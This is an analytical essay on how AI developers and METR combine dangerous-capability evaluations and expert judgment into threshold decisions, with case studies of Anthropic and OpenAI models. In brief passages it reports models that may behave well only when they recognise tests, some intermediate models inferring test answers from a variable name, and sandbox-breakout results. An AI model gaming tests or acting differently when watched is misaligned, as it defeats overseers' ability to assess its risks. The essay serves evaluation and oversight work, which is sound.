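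Anthropic goes further and has built its policy around arguments, because it can't say in advance which evaluations will be decisive. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the risks are contained, and the policy doesn't specify what form the argument takes. Anthropic admits the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

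### The case against

The main objection is that nobody knows the error rates of an expert panel. A developer can at least calculate what a 2-of-5 rule would do under stated assumptions, and outsiders can rerun the calculation with different assumptions. Nobody can do the same for "the chief executive considered the evidence". Defenders of expert judgment can fairly reply that the figures for the 2-of-5 rule are only as good as the guesses that go into them, but outsiders can see those guesses and dispute them.

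Inconsistency is easier to fix. If one expert's verdict varies from day to day, the developer can ask several experts and count or average their answers. But counting experts' votes has the same weakness as counting test results, because votes from colleagues who have read the same summary and talked to each other are not independent.

Incentives can also bias an expert's judgment. Suppose her reading of the evidence works like our usual test, with 5% false alarms and 20% false passes, and that pressure to release moves her cut-off half a standard deviation towards passing models. She would then raise false alarms only 1.6% of the time but pass 37% of dangerous models. This could happen without any dishonesty if she read borderline evidence a little more generously than before, and neither she nor anyone else could easily tell.

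To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, and says their income should not depend entirely on it and similar companies. The people who make the final decision can't meet that standard, so Anthropic relies on scrutiny from others. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, see the internal criticism.

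A fixed rule doesn't remove the incentive, since the same company still picks the tests and the cut-offs. But it has to pick them before it knows the results, which makes it much harder to aim for a particular verdict.

### Delphi and Cooke's method

Some methods keep human judgment while reducing some of these problems. The best known is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. A coordinator then shows everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median. Anonymity stops a senior person from swaying the others and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

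Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's first answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. However, the rounds can lead experts to agree on an inaccurate answer, and Delphi does not show which experts are worth listening to.

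Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that does. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes a set of calibration questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon, and the experts don't.
2. For these and for the real questions, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert on accuracy, meaning how plausible the results would be if the stated ranges were right. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth in only five cases out of ten, the probability of doing so badly by chance is about 0.2%.
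4. The analyst also scores how informative the ranges are, so that nobody can do well by making them enormous.
5. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is too low.

Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies by calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. The panel using these weights did better than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies.

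An AI developer could use this today by asking its experts to predict the next model's scores on benchmarks it hasn't run yet, or how many hours a model will need to complete a certain attack. It would have the answers in weeks and learn which of its experts are overconfident. But it wouldn't learn whether someone who predicts benchmark scores well is also good at judging whether a novice could make a weapon, which is what the threshold depends on.

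### Arguments with several legs

Experts often explain their verdict by giving several separate lines of evidence. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If one leg fails, the others are meant to still support the conclusion.

Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) worked out how much a second leg adds. They modelled a claim that a safety system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, will hardly ever fail when needed. One leg was statistical testing and the other a formal check of the software. In a fairly plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third, which is a useful gain but far less than people might expect from a quite different kind of evidence.

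Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a second leg that fully supports the claim can leave us less confident than we were with one. They did not say whether this happens with real experts and real systems, but it could, because a good result can mean either that the system is safe or that the test can't detect that it is unsafe. More good results can strengthen the second explanation.

Our usual tests show the effect if we add a shared fault. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and one time in ten the harness is broken in a way that makes every test negative, whatever the model can do. Otherwise the tests err independently. If all the results are negative, this is the probability that the model is dangerous:

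| Tests, all negative | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 40 | 32% |

If a fault were impossible, four negatives would bring the probability down to 0.2%. Because a fault is possible, the fifth negative and every later one raise the probability instead. Twenty working tests would on average raise one false alarm on a harmless model, so twenty negatives suggest that the tests aren't working. In 2016, Lachlan Gunn and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups, where something may be wrong with the line-up if every witness picks the same person. A developer can check for a fault with little extra work by including some tasks that the model can certainly do. If the model fails those, the harness is broken.

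Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a multi-legged argument about misalignment, which here means a model having harmful goals of its own. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that the company has not noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". It has four legs:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
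- Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train models badly suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training these models went through would have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment tests.

None of the legs alone supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each leg starts from even odds. If the legs are independent, multiplying their odds gives a 0.6% probability of misalignment. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability is no lower than the 15% from the strongest leg. Under these assumed numbers, "very unlikely" could mean anything between 0.6% and 15%.

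A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead both the alignment tests and the people drawing on experience with earlier models, so the two may share some errors. Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from Anthropic's rating of very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. This reason differs from the report's and will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version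 of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

### Sixteen colleagues and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of expert judgment settling whether a model had crossed a threshold. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) said the model had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

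Most of the automated tests were saturated, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Before follow-up, five of the 16 had given a more worrying answer than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model when they reconsidered. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five never directly gave a new answer, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

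Under an any-of rule, the first set of answers would have put the model over the threshold, and under a majority rule they would not have. Anthropic hadn't said beforehand which rule it would use. It also went back only to the five, which is like rerunning only the positive tests, as we saw earlier. Asking all 16 again would have been fairer, because if five people misunderstood the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the other.

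METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers the follow-up a minor issue. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and saw no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It worried more about the survey's answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was zero would have chosen the same option. If a false pass is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the verdict should depend on whether the chance is above or below about 1%, which couldn't be determined from the survey's answers. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a number.

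METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents read that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The sample of 16 was also small. If one employee in ten thought the model was past the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

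METR doubts that employees can judge how much AI affects their work, partly because of its own experiments. In one from 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own evaluations and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision. The verdict was probably right, but this doesn't make the survey a good way to reach it.

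Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone. It had promised that for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, it would write a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. In effect, it declared the threshold not crossed but took one of the precautions anyway, a sensible use of a partial override towards caution. METR (2026) also reviewed that report.

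### A threshold at two and an estimate just below it

Later in 2026 the question became whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is part of the current threshold for automated research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests were saturated.

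The public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version could not tell that the verdict was so close.

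METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models in use in July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day METR published a second and deeper study, for which Anthropic had given it internal data and interviews with staff. The estimates now available are these:

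| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| One indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's capability index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team, October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them) |

The system card's figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the others from Brinsa.

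A formula wouldn't have settled this. If the rule had been "crossed when the index has sped up by a factor of two", the threshold would not have been crossed in the main analysis, which found a factor of 1.9. But the answer changes with the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Somebody has to use judgment to choose an assumption, even if a formula is applied afterwards. The developer could at least choose before seeing which answer each assumption gives.

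The threshold also requires that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling. METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80% and called this a subjective estimate. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. The speedup also doesn't measure AI's share of the increase, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for it to run.

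Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust one group's judgment of evidence they can't see, on a question where the group wasn't unanimous.

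People who looked at the same findings reached different verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who make the final decision, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

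They disagree less about the facts than about what to do when the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is near 50%. If the aim is to avoid false passes, a 50% chance is far more than enough to declare the threshold crossed. But under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as below the threshold until the question is settled.

The verdict also affects how much scrutiny follows. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the published report is heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times, and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. But if a company wrongly decides that its model is below the threshold, it is no longer required to have the review that might have caught the mistake.

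## How AI safety frameworks combine their evaluations

Two named officers at Anthropic decide whether the evidence shows that a threshold has been met. Other developers also leave much of this decision to people, but several of their frameworks at least specify which results should start the process.

METR's template for AI safety frameworks is stricter than most because it uses an any-of rule. The developer lists a score limit for each evaluation, and exceeding any one limit is enough to declare the threshold crossed.

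Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model for a closer look before it becomes dangerous. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't specify how several early-warning results combine into one alert.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) starts with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. Models that do well get a deeper assessment, which ends in a rating for each dangerous capability. This is an all-of rule, because Microsoft declares a threshold crossed only if a model stands out at both stages. A model that was exceptional at virology but ordinary overall might never get the deeper assessment.

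Irregular, a security lab that tests models for cyber capabilities, reports success rates by difficulty level. This distinguishes a model that solves half of the easy challenges from one that solves half of the hard ones, a difference that an overall average can obscure. But someone still has to decide which level matters and what success rate at that level is too high.

| Source | What it specifies | Rule for declaring the threshold crossed |
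|---|---|---|
| METR's template | The model must stay below every listed score | Any-of |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | One automated test at its cut-off lets the advisory group declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deep dive | Any-of to raise the question, expert judgment to settle it |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Early-warning tests, then a closer look | Staged, with no stated rule for combining results |
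| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | General benchmarks, then a deeper assessment | All-of across the stages, with judgment in the second |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A reviewed risk assessment | Expert judgment, with no stated rule for scores |
| Irregular's cyber tests | Success rates by difficulty level | None stated |

Only METR's template specifies how many positive results are needed to conclude that a threshold has been crossed. Developers have a fair reason for leaving this out, because they replace their tests every few months, but they could state a rule without naming the tests. For example, "any positive result in the current set of tests means the threshold has been crossed" would still apply after the tests changed, and outsiders would know whether to expect more false positives or more false negatives.

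### OpenAI's framework in 2026

The *Preparedness Framework* in the table is version 2, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI's determinations three months later still used the levels High and Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (unrelated to Microsoft's document of the same name), which applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

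According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released with that rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses headings to separate the evaluations "used to assess" a level from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which tests make up the battery, but the headings alone don't specify how many positives are enough. If an informational test produced an alarming result, OpenAI would also have to decide, after seeing it, whether it counted.

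Some of these tests have no cut-off, so they can't count as positive and can influence a verdict only through somebody's judgment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI does not yet have a cut-off for it.

### Astra's four biology tests

The system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra contains enough numbers to try different rules on a real model. OpenAI used four automated tests for the High threshold in biology. All four measure laboratory troubleshooting, which the company thinks is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Because they test the same capability, it makes sense to count how many are positive.

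| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scores above the cut-off on every test except ProtocolQA if refusals count as correct. On raw scores, it also falls short on tacit knowledge, so it is above the cut-off on only two of the four tests.

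### What to do with a refusal

The raw score counts every question Astra refused as one it could not answer, and the adjusted score counts them all as questions it could answer, so the two scores are bounds. Three of the tests give the same result at both bounds, so the refusals don't matter for them. Only the result of the tacit-knowledge test changes.

On that test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and got 6 wrong. It refused the other 16 or didn't fully answer them. It would have needed ten of those 16 to reach 80%. Since it was right on 86% of the questions it fully answered, it would almost certainly have reached 80%, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

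That last condition could plausibly hold, because a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may also be the hardest.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) instead excludes refused questions from its knowledge-test scores. This method would give Astra about 60%, 43%, 86% and 57% on the four tests above. The same three tests would be positive as under OpenAI's method, but the tacit-knowledge result would be less reliable because it would be based on only 44 questions.

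Counting refusals as correct protects against false passes, but it also raises the scores of models that refuse more often. A model that refused every question would score 100% and test positive on everything. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in adjusted scores to safety training, not to greater ability. Increases in adjusted scores over time may therefore partly reflect more refusals.

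The best solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only". OpenAI did this for its Critical tests in biology. If it had also published helpful-only scores for the High tests, readers would not have to guess about the 16 questions.

### The same scores under three rules

OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. The table shows the result each rule would give with and without them. A majority means more than half of the tests.

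| Tests and scoring | Positive tests | Any-of | Majority | All-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, refusals counted as correct | 3 of 4 | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| All four, raw scores | 2 of 4 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Without the two possibly saturated tests, either scoring | 1 of 2 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Astra meets the threshold under an any-of rule because it is far over the cut-off on the virology test, however that test is scored. It fails under an all-of rule because it falls short on ProtocolQA either way. Only the majority verdict changes, so a developer using a majority rule could put Astra on either side of the threshold by choosing how to score 16 refusals or by retiring two tests.

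OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. That decision fits an any-of rule and, with OpenAI's own scoring, also a majority rule, so it doesn't show which rule the company used, if any. OpenAI had made the same choice for ChatGPT agent in 2025, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

I would read one positive result out of two as some evidence of danger, even though it is a tie under a majority rule. If each test had our usual error rates and erred independently, one positive and one negative would give a joint likelihood ratio of 3.4 in favour of danger. Two positives out of four would give 11, and three out of four about 860.

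These ratios assume that only 5% of harmless models test positive. The share might instead be 40%, because many models can beat biologists at written questions without being much use to a beginner in the lab. One positive and one negative result would then have a combined ratio of 0.67, which is mild evidence of safety. The main dispute about such tests is how often harmless models test positive. Laboratory studies with novices could settle it, but more questions of the same kind can't.

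### How much of this is luck

A score on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. For the raw tacit-knowledge score, this is √(0.633 × 0.367/60), or 6.2 percentage points. The next table gives Astra's distance from each cut-off in standard errors, with negative values for scores below the cut-off.

| Test | Standard error, raw / adjusted | Distance, raw | Distance, adjusted |
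|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 2.8 / 2.7 points | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 4.7 / 4.8 points | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 6.2 / 3.9 points | −2.7 | 2.6 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 4.0 / 3.9 points | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The virology result is beyond reasonable doubt, at least for this kind of question. The tacit-knowledge result is either 2.7 standard errors below the cut-off or 2.6 above it, depending on how refusals are treated, so that choice matters far more here than sampling error.

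The formula is only approximate. Some of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of questions (41.36% of 108 is 44.7), so they are presumably averages over several runs, which would make the errors slightly smaller. The error on TroubleshootingBench could be larger, because its 156 questions come from 52 laboratory protocols, three on each. If Astra always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would effectively have 52 questions. The standard error of the raw score would then be 6.9 points, and Astra's score would be 1.7 standard errors over the cut-off.

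The cut-offs are noisy too, because OpenAI derived them from the scores of small groups of experts. For three of the tests, the cut-off is about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. The virology test had 36 experts, ProtocolQA had 19 and TroubleshootingBench had 12. With 12 experts, there is a 7% chance that all of them score below the true 80th percentile of the profession.

On ProtocolQA, Astra falls 8.6 points short of the cut-off with refusals counted as correct. If the 19 scientists' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the cut-off would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Including the error in Astra's own score raises the standard error of the shortfall to 6.9 points. A model exactly at the true cut-off would then fall at least this far short about one time in ten. The only negative result among the four tests is therefore fairly weak, and so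 is the all-of verdict that depends on it.

The tacit-knowledge cut-off was calculated differently from the other three. OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question, and these answers were right 80% of the time. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than most members' own answers, so this cut-off is probably stricter than the others. With a cut-off calculated like the other three, Astra might have been positive even on its raw score.

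More fundamentally, all four cut-offs compare the model with experts, while the High threshold concerns help to novices. The cut-offs may be too high, because a model could be worse than most virologists and still greatly help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. But answering questions about failed experiments is only part of what a novice would need, so they may instead be too low. I don't see how anyone could tell which is true without the laboratory studies.

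The tests may also share faults that these standard errors don't include, such as weak elicitation. Outsiders can't easily check for such faults. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. The weak points in all of them included detailed lists of elicitation conditions and examples of the test material.

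### Retiring a test changes the rule

When nearly every new model tests positive on an evaluation, the result no longer helps to tell models apart, so there is a good case for retiring the evaluation. But retiring it can have a surprisingly large effect on threshold determinations unless the developer also adjusts the rule for combining results.

Suppose a developer requires positives on three of four tests, and two of the tests have become so easy that every new model is positive on both. A positive on either of the other two is then enough, so the majority rule works like an any-of rule on the two tests that still distinguish between models.

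Now the developer retires the two easy tests and keeps requiring a majority. A majority of two is two, so the rule has become all-of. With our usual error rates and independent tests:

| | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 3-of-4, with two tests always positive | 9.75% | 4% |
| After: majority of the two remaining tests | 0.25% | 36% |

The developer would miss nine times as many dangerous models and might describe the change as routine maintenance. To keep its old error rates, it would have to require a positive result from only one of the two remaining evaluations.

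Under a METR-style rule, a saturated test puts every new model over the threshold for as long as it stays on the list, so the other tests can't affect the verdict. Removing it makes the other tests count again, but can also clear models that the saturated test was correctly flagging.

TroubleshootingBench isn't obviously saturated in the ordinary sense, since Astra's raw score is only 48%, though benchmarks sometimes stall well below 100%, for example because some of their answers are wrong. The test was still listed eight weeks later in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model. The tacit-knowledge test wasn't listed under its old name, but there was a section called "Biorisk knowledge".

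A developer that changes its battery of evaluations should run both the old and new versions at least once on the new model and a few earlier ones. If an earlier model is over the threshold on the old version but below it on the new one, the change of tests is responsible, because the model is the same.

### The Critical threshold in biology

OpenAI ran an old and a new set of tests side by side for its Critical threshold in biology. The old set had three tests. OpenAI kept one, retired two and added three new ones, and it published Astra's results on all six.

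On the new battery of four, Astra was negative every time:

| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

In each test, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. For at least one of the tests where OpenAI ran two versions, it used the better score. This is a cautious any-of rule within the battery.

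With no positives, every counting rule clears the model, so the result here depends only on the cut-offs. The choice of rule made a large difference at the High level, but it makes none here.

A false pass would mean that Astra has Critical capability and all four tests missed it. If four independent tests each missed 20% of dangerous models, only 0.16% of those models would get past all four. But all four tests use prediction as a stand-in for designing something new, and a survey of the same 14 experts helped to set three of the cut-offs, so the tests could miss the same models. If a quarter of each test's misses came from a shared cause, about 5% of dangerous models would get past all four.

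A model can also pass when it should not, even if every test result is correct. Like the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, this threshold can be crossed in two ways. A model can help an expert develop a dangerous new biological threat, or it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. All four tests concern the design of new biology, which belongs mainly to the first route. A model that was unremarkable at these predictions but could run a laboratory on its own would correctly test negative on all four, yet could still cross the threshold by the second route.

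OpenAI seems aware of the gap. Its workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped it identify five obstacles to monitor: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. The four tests cover only novel design. The simulated laboratory test for GPT-6.2 Astra covers automation but has no cut-off yet. OpenAI also asked two experts to try to get ideas for new threats from that model. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-6.2 Astra, and by extension its predecessor, but it is the opinion of only two people.

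### Where the Critical cut-offs came from

OpenAI calls all its cut-offs at this level preliminary and expects to change them. It set the cut-off for the packaging test at 0.600 after consulting experts inside and outside the company. A simple baseline built on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the cut-off. Astra fell short by 0.072, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the test has 1,100 items and the standard error of Astra's score is only about 0.02. But a cut-off of 0.5 would have made the result positive, and under an any-of rule that would have put Astra over the Critical threshold.

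The other three results are less sensitive to the choice of cut-off. The cut-off for protein function would have to fall by a third to make Astra positive, and the one for cell entry by 40%. Publishing the 14 experts' individual answers would show how well expert opinion supports these results. For protein function, the support is strong if all the experts named values near 0.60, but not if a few said 0.35.

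A developer should also check that somebody or something can reach each cut-off. It could give the tests to specialised software, or to scientists who can do the work the threshold describes. If they also fall short, a model's negative result shows only that the cut-off is very high.

Replacing the two old tests didn't change Astra's verdict, because it had also scored below their cut-offs, with 0% against a cut-off of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other. By the formulas, going from three tests to four under an any-of rule lowers the false-pass rate from 0.8% to 0.16% and raises the false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 18.5%. The real change was probably larger, because scores so far below the cut-offs suggest that the two old tests had little chance of flagging anything, which would have left the old battery with effectively one test.

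The retired tests had other faults. In the one where Astra scored 0%, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins bound to a target. OpenAI deliberately didn't tell the model that exactly one did, but some intermediate versions worked it out from a variable name in the test environment containing "single_true". A model that knows this can pick one candidate at random and be right 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the cut-off. In the other retired test, a second AI system's predictions served as the correct answers, so a model could do well by copying that system's mistakes.

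These are good reasons to retire a test, and OpenAI says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. The timing matters because a developer that replaces tests after seeing the results can pick ones that give the verdict it wants. OpenAI published both sets of scores, so readers can at least confirm that the model's clearance didn't depend on the switch. Readers will need to be able to confirm the same when OpenAI revises the preliminary cut-offs.

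### Rules inside the tests

Each test combines many small results into one score before anyone combines the tests. The same rules appear within each test, and they can change its score a great deal.

The virology test uses an all-of rule: each question has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, Astra's raw score of 56% would mean that it judged about 91% of the statements correctly, and the experts' average of 22% would mean that they judged about 78% correctly. A 13-point difference in accuracy on individual statements would therefore produce a 34-point difference in the score.

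SRE-Bench, in which the model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, combines two rules. A challenge counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. OpenAI also reports the best of four attempts, which is an any-of rule. A model that meets each objective 90% of the time, independently, would solve a challenge on 53% of its attempts, but would solve it at least once in four attempts 95% of the time.

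ExploitBench uses partial credit with an override. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in the V8 engine, and for each one the model can demonstrate up to 16 steps towards a complete attack. Its score for the flaw is the share of steps it demonstrates across five attempts. If the model runs its own code on the target in any attempt, it gets full marks for that flaw, whatever steps it skipped. This is sensible because a model that has completed the attack doesn't need to prove it could have done every step.

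All of these choices are acceptable, but a cut-off applies only to the scoring rule it was set for. If a developer compares a model's best of four attempts with experts' single attempts, it will get too many positives.

### How OpenAI judged Astra Critical in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had rated Critical in any area. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High.

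The system card, published two days later, compares the two models on a long list of tests. The last four rows are Irregular's.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, breaking out of restricted software | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
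| CyScenarioBench, long attacks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

OpenAI gives cut-offs for its biology benchmarks but not for its cyber benchmarks. Without cut-offs, no cyber result can be counted as positive, so this verdict could not have come from a rule that requires any, most or all of the results to be positive. OpenAI's staff instead looked at all the evidence and judged that it met the definition.

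(The judgment on AI self-improvement in the same card is similar. The text mentions a cut-off for only one of the five tests, in which Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own research and fell short. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the High threshold. Eleven weeks later it put GPT-6.2 Astra above it.)

The evidence on Astra's cybersecurity abilities was mixed. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser, and Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular saw Astra find serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges.

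An all-of rule would have cleared Astra on Irregular's results alone. I think OpenAI was right not to reason that way, because a success is more informative than a failure here. If a model produces an attack and experts confirm that it works, the model can do it, so a false alarm about that target is very unlikely. This removes the usual drawback of an any-of rule, which is that false alarms accumulate across tests. Ten tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flag 40% of harmless models, but if careful checking brings each rate down to 0.1%, they flag only 1%.

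A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may only have needed more time or better tools. In OpenAI's browser assessment, Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself and first succeeded after 29 hours. If the experts had stopped at 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure. There are also only seven Elite challenges. Even if Astra could solve a third of all challenges that hard, it would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

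A sceptic could accept every result in the card and still conclude that Astra was close to the threshold but not yet over it. The exploit condition requires a model to defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts described two targets, one of which at first lacked some of the protections in the public version. Deciding whether two targets support a claim about "many" takes judgment, as does deciding whether Irregular's negative results on fully hardened targets count against that claim.

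This disagreement had a limited effect on the safeguards because OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, and the September verdict kept them in place. The August and September statements required very different evidence. The August statement needed only enough evidence to make clearance impossible, which a few days of testing could supply.
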